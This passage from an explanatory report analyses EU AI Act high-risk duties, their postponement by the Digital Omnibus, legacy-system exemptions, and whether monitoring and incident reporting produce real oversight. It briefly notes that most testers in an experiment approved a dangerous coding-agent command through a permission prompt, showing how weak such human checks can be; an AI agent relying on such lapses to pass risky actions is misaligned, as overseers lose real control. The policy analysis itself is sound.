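| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people, monitor, keep logs, suspend if necessary | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on live performance | 2 August 2026, in form | 2 August 2026, in form |
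| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026, in form | 2 August 2026, in form |

### Why the dates moved

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

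The new start dates cover the parts of the Act containing Articles 14 and 26, but not the part containing Articles 72 and 73, which require monitoring and incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, therefore lists those two duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, and the amended Act exempts most systems launched before then. On the most natural reading, Articles 72 and 73 are in force but have almost nothing to apply to.

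That exemption may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A lender that buys a credit-scoring system in 2027 could run it for ten years without coming under Article 26, if the design stays the same. The provider can also keep selling new copies of that design. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the benefits office would have four years if it launched its assistant in the summer of 2026.

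The exemption depends on whether the system changes, regardless of changes in the world around it. The lender's scoring system could become much less accurate because interest rates had doubled, yet remain exempt because its design had not changed. This is nearly the opposite of what oversight of a drifting system needs. Systems based on language models may come under the duties sooner because their suppliers update them so often, but providers and regulators will have to decide which updates are significant. For example, adding one line to a system prompt measurably lowered the quality of Claude Code's work, but few lawyers would consider that a redesign.

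The Omnibus also softened the monitoring duty. The original Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set a compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the postponed duties begin. Providers can therefore fit their plans to their products, which makes sense because a sepsis alarm and a CV filter need different checks. But they can also write vague plans, and regulators will find it harder to compare providers.

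Enforcement will be stronger for some systems than for others. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can demand information, carry out inspections and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income on companies that refuse to cooperate. National authorities supervise most of the rest, and their late start was one reason for the postponement.

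Both sets of rules also leave out systems that can do great harm. Robodebt applied a fixed formula. The American guidance excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, and the AI Act does not count a program as AI if people alone wrote its rules. A government that wanted to prevent another Robodebt would need a rule covering all automated decisions, however simple the program. The EU's high-risk list also omits house-price models and coding agents.

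### Do these duties produce oversight or paperwork?

Supporters of such duties can point to the hospitals, where Paige Nong's team suggested that local testing was lacking partly because people believed nobody required it. A legal duty would remove that reason. It also sets fixed dates for review, which helps because checking tends to fade when nothing seems wrong. An inventory helps staff keep track of models they might otherwise forget to monitor.

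Critics reply that the effort of complying goes into documents. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and allowed more time. A participant in NIST's workshops said compliance procedures had become so burdensome that an organisation could take months to approve a field study of how people used its AI. If this is common, rules meant to protect people can delay research into whether AI is harming them.

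The two sides disagree more about which behaviour duties change than about whether they change any. Regulators can easily check that a monitoring plan exists, but finding out whether the monitoring would catch a fault takes much more work. For example, if Article 14 applied to coding agents, a provider could cite an agent's permission prompt as human oversight, even though most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. But the article also says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", so regulators could ask the provider to plant known errors and report what share the users caught.

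Duties to report incidents have a different weakness: an organisation can report only what it notices. American manufacturers already have to report certain problems with medical devices to the FDA. Ren and colleagues searched those reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search matched names, so it may have missed some reports, and a manufacturer can discover a fault in its own laboratory before it affects a patient. Still, anyone relying on incident reports alone would have had no warning of problems with about half of the recalled devices.

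Article 73 could reward providers for not looking for incidents. Its reporting deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so if two companies have equally faulty systems, the one that monitors more carefully will have to file more reports. A regulator who treats the number of reports as a measure of danger will then investigate the more careful company. Article 72 is meant to prevent this by requiring providers to collect data actively, so effective reporting depends on someone enforcing that requirement.

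A regulator could get a better idea of whether oversight is working by asking what it has changed. An examiner might choose 20 models at random from a bank's inventory and ask when monitoring last raised a concern about each one, who received it and what they did. If monitoring had not led to a correction or restriction for any of the 20 in five years, the examiner would have good reason to score some of their recent output independently, even though the models could be excellent. This would take more skill than reading a plan, and several participants in NIST's workshops said qualified people were hard to hire.

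The new American guidance may also allow a direct test, because it is aimed mainly at banks above $30 billion. Researchers with access to supervisors' records could compare banks just below that size with banks just above it, before and after April 2026. If the old guidance sustained oversight, faulty models at the smaller banks should start to run longer before anyone corrects them. If it mainly produced paperwork, those banks should save money without that delay. Few banks are near the threshold, and the larger ones are also free to depart from the guidance, so only a large difference would show up clearly.
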